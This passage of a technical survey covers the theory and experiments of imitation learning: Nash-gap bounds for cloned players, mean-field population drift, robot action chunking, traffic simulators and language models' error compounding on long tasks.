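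$$\frac{(2n-1)\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which Bergerault and colleagues round up to 2nε/(1 − γ)². With a fixed horizon, the same argument gives (2n − 1)εH(H+1)/2. For two players with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.98, the bound is 7.5 out of a maximum of 100.

Few games have dominant strategies, so Bergerault and colleagues also define a weaker condition, *δ-continuity* of best responses. Suppose the other players' policies differ from the experts' by at most ε, on average over the states that the experts visit. The condition is that every best response to them differs from player i's expert policy by at most δ(ε), averaged over the same states. The Nash gap is then at most

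$$\frac{2n\varepsilon+\delta(\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With dominant strategies, δ is 0. In the game with the junction, δ is 2, its largest possible value, even when ε is 0. The condition works because a deviator who behaves almost like an expert in the experts' states rarely leaves those states.

The bound is useful only if δ is very small. For γ = 0.98, the bound is below the maximum of 100 only when 2nε + δ(ε) is below 0.04. The condition also excludes equilibria in which players randomise, even if cloning works well there. In matching pennies, each expert tosses a fair coin, so every policy is a best response. Always choosing heads is at L1 distance 1 from a coin toss, so δ is at least 1 for every ε. Yet an opponent can gain at most ε per round from a copy with cloning error ε.

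Adding a reward for randomness to the game can fix this, because each player then has a single best response that changes smoothly. In a small game of tag, increasing this reward tended to lower δ.

### Generalising to states that no expert visited

The lower bounds treat states as unrelated, but in practice a driver who has never seen a particular junction has seen similar ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, studied games in which such similarity helps. In a *linear Markov game*, a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers describes each state s together with one player's action a. When the other players are experts, the player's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of this vector.

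Their coefficient compares average features instead of individual states. At each step, let φ̄ be the average feature vector when a best responder to some policy plays against experts, and let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the experts' own play. The coefficient C_φ is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi}$$

over steps, players and best responses. It is large if a deviation leads in a direction that the recordings hardly cover. Suppose a deviation leads to a situation that no expert has met, but whose features equal those of half the recorded situations, and the other half have features at right angles to these. C_max is infinite, while the expression above is only √2.

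Cloning then needs on the order of H⁵·C_φ²·d/g² runs to reach a Nash gap of g, omitting logarithms and a constant for the size of the game's parameters. The result assumes that policies based on the features can approximate the experts. Viano and colleagues show that C_φ never exceeds C_max.

Good features must be coarse enough to connect new states with recorded ones, and detailed enough to describe the game. If all state-action pairs share the same features, C_φ is 1, but the assumptions hold only in games where the next state never depends on the current one. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the recorded states provide no information about new ones, and the earlier lower bound applies again. For linear Markov games in which C_φ is large, Viano and colleagues give an algorithm that queries the expert. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of features d, but not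 on C_φ. A neural-network version clearly outperformed cloning in Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

### From a few players to very many

Cloning can therefore fail in two ways. Missing coverage can do harm even when ε is 0, but only if a player deviates. In the mean-field limit, the population can drift even if no player deviates, but only when ε is above 0. No published theorem appears to cover the transition from the first case to the second as n grows.

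The bounds above become useless for large n. The bound for dominant strategies grows in proportion to n. *Learning Equilibria from Data* sketches an extension of its own bound to n players, with a factor of n and the number of shared states under the square root. If each of 10 players can be in 3 positions, there are 59,049 shared states.

The proof for one copy gives part of the answer for drift. If we treat all n players as a single agent with a joint policy, then when all of them are copies, each player's loss is at most nεH(H+1)/2. For a fixed number of players, the loss therefore cannot grow exponentially with the horizon. Exponential growth requires a large population, in which somebody makes a mistake early in almost every run. In the attractor game with L = 0.5 and 50 steps, the loss divided by ε can exceed a billion in the mean-field limit. With n players, the joint bound limits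 this ratio to 1,275n, so a finite population needs at least about 780,000 players to reach a billion.

A large n does not by itself solve the problem of missing coverage, because one player can keep its influence however many others there are. Adding a million spectators to the game with the junction proves this, since the deviator's gain stays at H − 2.

The situation is different if players affect each other only through the shares of players in each state, as in a mean-field game. The following argument is an inference from the constants in the mean-field proofs, not a published result. Suppose each player sees only its own state and the copies are perfect in every state that the experts visit. Run the game twice with the same random draws, once with a deviator and once without. The deviator changes the shares by an L1 distance of at most 2/n. Let D_k be the expected share of other players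 whose state differs between the two runs at step k. A player whose state is still the same in both runs then moves differently with probability at most L_P(D_k + 1/n), so

$$D_{k+1}\le D_k+L_P\left(D_k+\tfrac1n\right),\qquad D_k\le\frac{(1+L_P)^k-1}{n}.$$

Players who are in the same state in both runs are in states the recordings cover, so they act as experts would. With L_P = 0.1 and 10,000 players, at most 1.2% of the other players are in different states in the two runs after 50 steps. For a fixed horizon H, the gain from missing coverage therefore shrinks like 1/n, although n may have to grow exponentially with H to keep the gain small. Yardim and colleagues found the same kind of requirement for the mean-field approximation itself. Drift would then be the main problem in such games when the population is large.

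The argument fails if players watch each other. Suppose every driver can see whether any car has stopped, and no car ever stops in the recordings. If one driver stops, all the copies are in a state they have never seen, no matter how many copies there are. The mean-field bound with common noise excludes this case by assuming that policies change only gradually with the population distribution, which one car out of a million barely changes. Cloning doesn't guarantee that a copy's policy meets this assumption.

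## Experiments with single copies and with copied populations

An upper bound on the loss has to hold for the worst task that meets its assumptions, so the loss on any one task may grow much more slowly than the bound allows. Even a loss that barely grows satisfies a quadratic or exponential bound, which means an experiment can agree with the bound without testing it. To find out how the loss depends on the horizon, researchers have to run the same task at several lengths. For a population, they also have to vary how strongly its members affect one another. Few of the studies below vary the task length, and none varies both length and interaction strength.

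### The same task at different lengths

The early tests used video games. Ross and Bagnell, and a year later Ross and colleagues, trained controllers to steer in a kart-racing game from images of the screen. In the tests by Ross and colleagues, extra laps of expert driving did not stop the cloned controller from falling off the track, while the controller trained with DAgger eventually stopped falling off. But these tests varied the amount of training and kept the task the same length, so they provide little evidence on whether error grows with H².

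Foster and colleagues varied the run length H directly, from 50 to 500 in the first two of their four tasks. For each task and each value of H, they used a neural network as the expert, recorded a number of its runs, and trained a copy with the same architecture, starting from new random weights. Because the architectures matched, the copy could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, so misspecification could not have caused any loss.

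| Task | What the agent does | Loss as the horizon grows, for a fixed number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moves the joints of a simulated stick figure to make it walk | About constant |
| Beamrider | Plays an Atari game from screen images, with nine possible actions | Constant or slightly lower |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slightly higher |
| Dyck | Completes a string of brackets so that all close in the right order | Higher |

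The losses in the table are scaled so that the expert earns at most 1 per run, regardless of its length. A constant loss on this scale means that the loss in ordinary rewards grows in proportion to H. For comparison, a car that steers into the inescapable ditch on average once in 10,000 steps would lose about 0.25% of the reward over 50 steps and about 2.5% over 500. The losses in Walker2d and Beamrider showed no such tenfold increase.

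These results do not contradict the H² theorem, since longer recordings can lower the error rate. The Car task shows this effect most clearly because the copy cannot recover from a collision, as in the example of the ditch with no exit. If the copy crashed at a constant rate per step, doubling the course length would nearly double its chance of crashing. The loss rose only slightly, so the copy must have crashed less often per step as the recordings got longer.

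In the bracket task, the loss did grow as H increased. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming harder to learn, because it has to track more open brackets in longer strings. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew much more with H for the bracket expert than for the Car expert, in line with the losses. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tasks, and large weights are only an indirect sign that a policy is hard to learn.

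The Walker2d result is also weaker support for the theory than it seems. The expert always chooses one exact combination of joint movements in each state, and the actions are continuous, so the horizon-free theorem gives no guarantee for this task. The constant loss comes from how walking works in this simulator, where many small joint errors probably correct themselves before the figure falls.

In Walker2d and Car, copies trained with squared error did about as well as copies trained with the log loss. In Beamrider, training with squared error failed altogether, even with 500 recorded runs. Foster and colleagues suspect numerical problems or poorly chosen settings.

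They also checked whether error on held-out recordings predicts how well the copy performs. In one training run on Walker2d, with 500 recordings of 500 steps, the held-out log loss tracked the copy's reward closely. With squared error the link was weaker, and some versions of the copy with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards. In Bagnell's racing game, held-out error was low even though the car drove off the road, so low held-out error suggests a good copy only in tasks where someone has checked this link.

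### Benchmarks on which cloning is too good

A benchmark can hide compounding because the copy rarely makes a mistake. The car from the earlier example steers into the ditch once in 10,000 steps. In 100 test runs of 50 steps each, there is a 61% chance that it never does so, and the copy would then appear perfect. If each run lasted 5,000 steps, the same policy would fail in about two runs out of five.

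Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call for benchmarks in a "Goldilocks" regime, where tasks are feasible but cloning does not easily solve them. They note that people have often encountered this regime in real applications. Comparisons between methods are uninformative outside it, because all methods succeed on easy tasks and fail on impossible ones. Their remedies for covariate shift assume that the expert can recover from a mistake in one step, which they concede is often a very strong requirement.

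The Walker2d and Beamrider results in the table above come from standard reinforcement learning tests that were not designed to make imitation hard. A flat curve on these tests is good evidence that cloning can work over 500 steps, but weak evidence about tasks where a small error leads to states the expert never visits.

### Systems built to make errors grow

Simchowitz and colleagues instead ran their experiment on a system from their own lower-bound proof. The system is stable if left alone, and the expert keeps one coordinate of the state at exactly zero. At each step, they measured that coordinate's largest deviation from zero so far, which shows directly how the error grows over time.

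Errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning with squared error. A *diffusion policy*, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved the result further. But all the learned policies ended up worse than taking random actions or no action, which led to larger errors at first, but ones that did not accumulate.

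That odd ranking would be expected from the proof. The system corrects itself when left alone, and the learned policies' actions destabilise it. Doing nothing is still not a good imitation of the expert, because the expert does act and the measure covers only the coordinate that the expert holds at zero. The experiment also does not show how common such systems are, because this one comes from a proof that needed a bad case.

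Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem on action chunking appeared earlier, tested chunking on a more ordinary task. They used the tool-hanging task from robomimic, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained networks on 100 expert runs to predict the next 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions, and varied how many of those actions the arm carried out before the network received the new state. Carrying out slightly more actions each time raised the success rate drastically. The number of actions the network had learned to predict mattered much less.

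The design rules out two other explanations for why chunking helps. The same trained network did better or worse depending only on how many actions it carried out at a time, so the benefit doesn't arise because a network learns the task better when trained to predict many actions. The network also received the full state, so chunks weren't compensating for information missing from camera images. That leaves the effect of frequent feedback, as in the theorem.

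The theorem requires a system that is stable on its own. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet this requirement, because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and absorbs small disturbances. The argument would not hold for a policy that controlled the motors directly.

They also tested adding noise to the expert's actions during recording. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, enough noise improved the copy about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, two of those methods, DAgger and DART, could do worse than plain noise. DAgger did poorly because the early copies moved so badly that the states they reached were of little use for training. This does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, which allows for poor early copies. DART repeatedly adjusts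 the noise to match the copy's errors, and sometimes adjusted it too aggressively.

None of these robot experiments varies the length of the task. They support the mechanism in the proofs, that feedback on a wrong prediction makes errors grow, but they do not measure how fast the errors grow.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models fail on long tasks because of a small constant error rate or because early errors make later ones more likely.

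With a constant rate the arithmetic is simple. A model that gets each step right with probability p, and never repairs a mistake, completes t steps with probability pᵗ. It completes a task with probability s up to a length of

$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The chance of finishing a task without a mistake falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test therefore makes tasks ten times as long possible. This is the passenger-seat argument applied to success until the first mistake instead of reward.

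To measure the rate, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The researchers count a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so that one early mistake does not make all later turns count as errors.

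In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and answered directly, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even for the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, the chance of having answered every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower on every turn, including the first. Instead, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

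Accuracy could fall over successive turns because the text the model reads gets longer or because that text contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy at that turn fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

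In the terms of cloning theory, a history without mistakes corresponds to the expert's states, and a history with the model's usual mistakes corresponds to the states the copy itself reaches. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two error rates that the proofs treat separately, while holding length fixed. Few experiments on covariate shift isolate this gap so cleanly. However, the researchers inserted the wrong answers artificially, and a model's real mistakes may follow different patterns.

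Larger models lost less accuracy as the number of turns grew, but they were still affected by earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

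Self-conditioning does not necessarily make the error rate keep rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an error at each turn is 1% plus half the share of earlier answers that were wrong. The error rate then rises towards 2% and levels off, so the number of wrong answers still grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. For the error rate to keep rising, the extra risk would have to match or exceed the share of earlier mistakes. The experiment shows that the risk rises with that share, but the outcome of long tasks depends on how steeply it rises.

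Self-conditioning disappeared in the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason in writing before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Training for success may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern, or the model may work out each turn afresh because it no longer sees its earlier reasoning. Two findings favour the second explanation. The thinking models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

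If the second reason is right, these models recover by avoiding the text that contains the mistake, whereas DAgger teaches a policy what to do after a mistake. Avoiding the text works only where the model can recompute the answer from inputs that its errors have not affected, which is not possible for a policy that has driven a car into a ditch.

Another test put the whole task into one turn and measured the largest number of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could add up no more than about six. With written reasoning, the 2025 models differed widely. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce the same result, calculated from the paper's figures.

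| Model | Longest sum at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

These are effective rates, because a model that reasons in writing may correct a mistake before it answers. They also apply only to adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, where there are many possible actions and several plans may be correct. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. Because the models had been through several kinds of training, the results concern language models in use and are only indirect evidence about pure behavioural cloning.

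### Three simulated populations

For populations, Lambrecht and Laurière ran the most detailed cloning experiments that measure exploitability. They computed an approximate equilibrium in each of three games with common noise, used it as the expert, and trained two kinds of copy. The *vanilla* copy observes only its own state, while the *adaptive* copy also observes the population distribution. For both, they measured the cloning error, the collective matching error, the reward of one copy among experts, and the exploitability when everyone is a copy. They did not report the loss everyone suffers when all are copies.

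In the smallest game, agents choose between two places and prefer the emptier one. With probability η, an outside force overrides an agent's choice and moves it according to a random distortion of the current population. In the *beach bar* game, people on a ring of 20 positions want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and random shocks move everyone at a given position together. The bar loses its appeal if more than 10% of the population is there. The *night clubs* game uses the same ring but has two clubs, and people like to gather. If a club is too full, its music stops, and the people who wanted to go there head for the other one.

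The horizon was 50 steps for the beach bar and 30 for the night clubs. In each game, Lambrecht and Laurière tried 25 combinations of two parameters, one for the common noise and one for the reward or the shape of the noise. They ran every combination five times, recomputing the expert each time. They report that the adaptive copy consistently did better than the vanilla one, although results varied a lot with the parameters. In the night clubs, its advantage in reward among experts was less clear.

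The learned policies show why. The adaptive copy reproduced most of the expert's reaction to the crowd, while the vanilla copy learned the expert's average action and used it regardless of the crowd. In the beach bar, for example, the expert responds differently to a crowded bar than to a crowd just beside it, but the vanilla copy acts the same in both cases.

More recordings would not have helped the vanilla copy. In the beach bar, each copy trained for 10,000 rounds, and each round simulated 1,000 experts under 50 new sequences of shocks, for a total of 500 million expert runs. The remaining errors must come from what the copy could observe, the network and the training procedure. The experiments therefore do not measure how many recordings cloning needs.

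### What these games leave untested

In the two larger games, the transitions do not depend on the population, so the population coupling L_P is 0. A person's next position depends only on their current position and action, the shock and a small random step. The population affects only the reward and, when policies react to the population, people's actions.

If neither the transitions nor the vanilla copy's policy depends on the crowd, the gap between copies and experts is not amplified, and the recursion from the proof limits it to at most nε after n steps. For adaptive copies, the same proof allows the gap to grow by a factor of 1 + L_E per step, where L_E limits how sharply policies react to the crowd. The vanilla copy therefore has a much better guarantee on drift for the same cloning error. The adaptive copy was still less exploitable in the experiments, evidently because its lower cloning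 error mattered more than any amplification.

A likely reason is the direction of the reaction, which L_E does not capture. At the beach, people leave a place that gets too crowded, which tends to undo an error in the population, but the proof has to allow for the possibility that their reaction could make the error worse. The night clubs are closer to that case because people there follow the crowd, though the capacity limit counteracts this when a club gets full.

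The exploitability theorem does not strictly apply to these games because it requires a finite reward coupling L_r. The rewards jump when the share of people at the bar or at a club crosses 10%, so no finite L_r exists. Even if the theorem applied, no possible result could contradict its bound, which multiplies the cloning error by more than 10¹⁵ with L_E = 1 and 50 steps.

In the smallest game the population affects the transitions, and the parameter η changes how strongly. It also changes how often an agent's own choice takes effect. At η = 0 the outside force never acts, so L_P is 0. At η = 1 it always acts, so no action has any effect and every policy has an exploitability of exactly 0. Raising η therefore strengthens the coupling but makes mistakes matter less, and a plot of exploitability against η mixes the two effects. The coupling has no finite limit in this game either, because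 when nearly all agents are in one place, an extreme shock can turn a tiny change in the population into a large change in where agents go.

The proofs assume that the experts are in exact equilibrium, but in all three games the experts come from an iterative computation, and in the larger games a neural network is then trained to reproduce its outcome. Part of a copy's exploitability may therefore come from the expert. This has little effect on the comparison between the two copies, which share an expert, but it would affect an estimate of how exploitability grows with ε.

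### A game of tag with noisy copies

Bergerault and colleagues did no training. In their game, two players move on a two-by-three grid, and one has to catch the other. When they collide, they swap roles. The discount factor is 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of five steps. The researchers computed the equilibrium of a version of the game that rewards randomness, added noise at 400 levels to the players' policies in every state, and calculated the best response to each noisy pair.

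The Nash gap rose with the cloning error, as did δ, which measures how far a best response moves away from the expert's policy. However, the curves plot the largest value found so far as the error increases, so they can't fall, whatever the data. Only their height is informative, and it stays below the theoretical bound.

That test is easy to pass. For two players and this discount factor, the bound is 25(4ε + δ), and no Nash gap in the game can exceed 10. Once ε reaches 0.1, the bound is at least 10 whatever δ is, so it must hold. Bergerault and colleagues think an ε of about 0.01 is achievable in small games with tens of thousands of examples. With that ε, the bound is informative as long as δ is below 0.36.

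The design also avoids missing coverage, the main danger in games with few players. The researchers added noise in every state, and the reward for randomness makes the experts try every action, so their play covers every reachable part of the grid. The experiment therefore shows the effect of moderate errors when coverage is complete. It doesn't show the effect of the horizon, because the discount factor never changes.

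### Traffic made of copied drivers

Traffic simulators need realistic drivers, and recordings of real drivers are the obvious data to learn them from. A simulator that uses the same learned policy for every car is a finite version of the population of copies described in the first section.

The simplest method trains a policy to control one car while all the others replay their recorded paths, and then puts the policy in every car. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) report in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* that such policies often cannot reliably control many vehicles on the same road. A small error by one car puts its neighbours in situations missing from the policy's training, and many cars may fail as a result.

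Their remedy extends GAIL, the adversarial method that rewards a policy for behaving like the expert. In *parameter-sharing GAIL*, one policy controls many cars during training as well as afterwards, so it learns in traffic produced by its own driving. Each change to the policy also changes the surrounding traffic, so training starts with few controlled cars and then adds more. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), a later account of the method, reports more stable simulation of whole road scenes. It also notes that real traffic only approximately satisfies the method's assumptions.

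The simple method's failure illustrates in practice the difference between the lone and the collective matching error. The policy had driven during training and so had been exposed to its own mistakes, but the method failed because the policy had never been exposed to the mistakes of other copies.

The parallel with the mean-field proofs is only approximate. In a mean-field game one agent cannot affect the rest, so fixing the others' behaviour while a single copy learns makes no difference. On a real road, the car behind the copy would brake if the copy braked. A car that replays its recorded path does not react, so the training scene was already unrealistic with a single copy in it.

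More recent simulators resemble language models. Their tokens are short movements from a finite set, and they predict the next one for each road user. Most are trained by plain cloning on recorded scenes. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) added a second stage of training in which the model drives. At each step, the vehicle makes whichever of the model's K most probable movements brings it closest to its recorded path. The model then learns to return to that path from wherever the vehicle has ended up.

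The idea resembles DAgger, but uses the recording instead of querying an expert. This works only near the recorded path, since the recording doesn't show what a car should do after turning into a different street. Choosing whichever of several probable movements is closest to the path keeps the vehicle near enough. The procedure needs no new data, reinforcement learning or adversarial training.

With this extra stage, a model with 7 million parameters outperformed one from the same family with 102 million, so training on its own states improved performance more than a fourteenfold increase in size did. The smaller model also ranked first in the Waymo Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated road users, when it was submitted.

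However, the benchmark scores how closely simulated motion resembles recorded motion in scenes lasting only seconds, while the theorems concern exploitability. No driver in the test deviates from the learned policy, so the score cannot show how much a driver would gain by deviating. For example, if the copies brake for any car that pushes in, but hardly any drivers in the recordings push in, the simulated traffic could look realistic even though a driver who pushed in at every junction would get home sooner than everyone else. Conversely, copies that accelerate slightly too smoothly would score lower for realism without giving any driver a reason to deviate.

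The score is closest to a collective matching error, because it compares recorded scenes with scenes in which the model controls the traffic. It is not a value loss either, since it does not count travel time or any other reward that drivers care about. A policy that matched the recorded traffic exactly would have no collective matching error, but this would rule out exploitation only if the mean-field assumptions held and the recorded drivers were in equilibrium. No realism benchmark tests whether the drivers were in equilibrium.

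### Designing a test of the exponential bound

A direct test would start from a known equilibrium, add errors of a chosen size, and calculate the best response while varying the population coupling and the horizon separately. Existing studies cover most of these steps. Bergerault and colleagues added errors by hand and calculated exact best responses. Ramponi and colleagues varied coupling and horizon in the attractor game, but plotted the value loss instead of exploitability.

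The choice of horizon has to depend on the size of the errors. The next table shows the step at which the proof's upper bound on the L1 distance between copies and experts reaches 2, the largest value that distance can take.

| Cloning error ε | No coupling | L_P = 0.1 | L_P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 56 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 80 | 23 |

In a game that follows the limit closely, exponential growth ends by about this step, because the populations are then as different as they can be. An experiment with an error of 0.01, a coupling of 0.5 and horizons of 50, 100 and 200 would miss the exponential phase. Exploitability would grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the coupling is harmless. Shorter horizons or much smaller errors would reveal the exponential growth. With a coupling of 0.1, the ratio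 of exploitability to ε should then rise by about 10% for each extra step, once the horizon is well beyond ten steps.

The choice of game matters as much, because the test requires a game in which a deviator can profit from the disorder among the copies. This is possible in the betting game but not in the attractor game.

Traffic simulators could provide a rougher test on a realistic task. Researchers could put a trained policy in a tenth of the cars, then half, then all of them, and run each scene for increasingly long periods. They could then use reinforcement learning to train one extra driver to get through this traffic as fast as possible without crashing. The time this driver saves compared with the copies is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better way to deviate may exist. Researchers would have to choose how to weigh time against safety, because the recordings do not contain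 the drivers' rewards.
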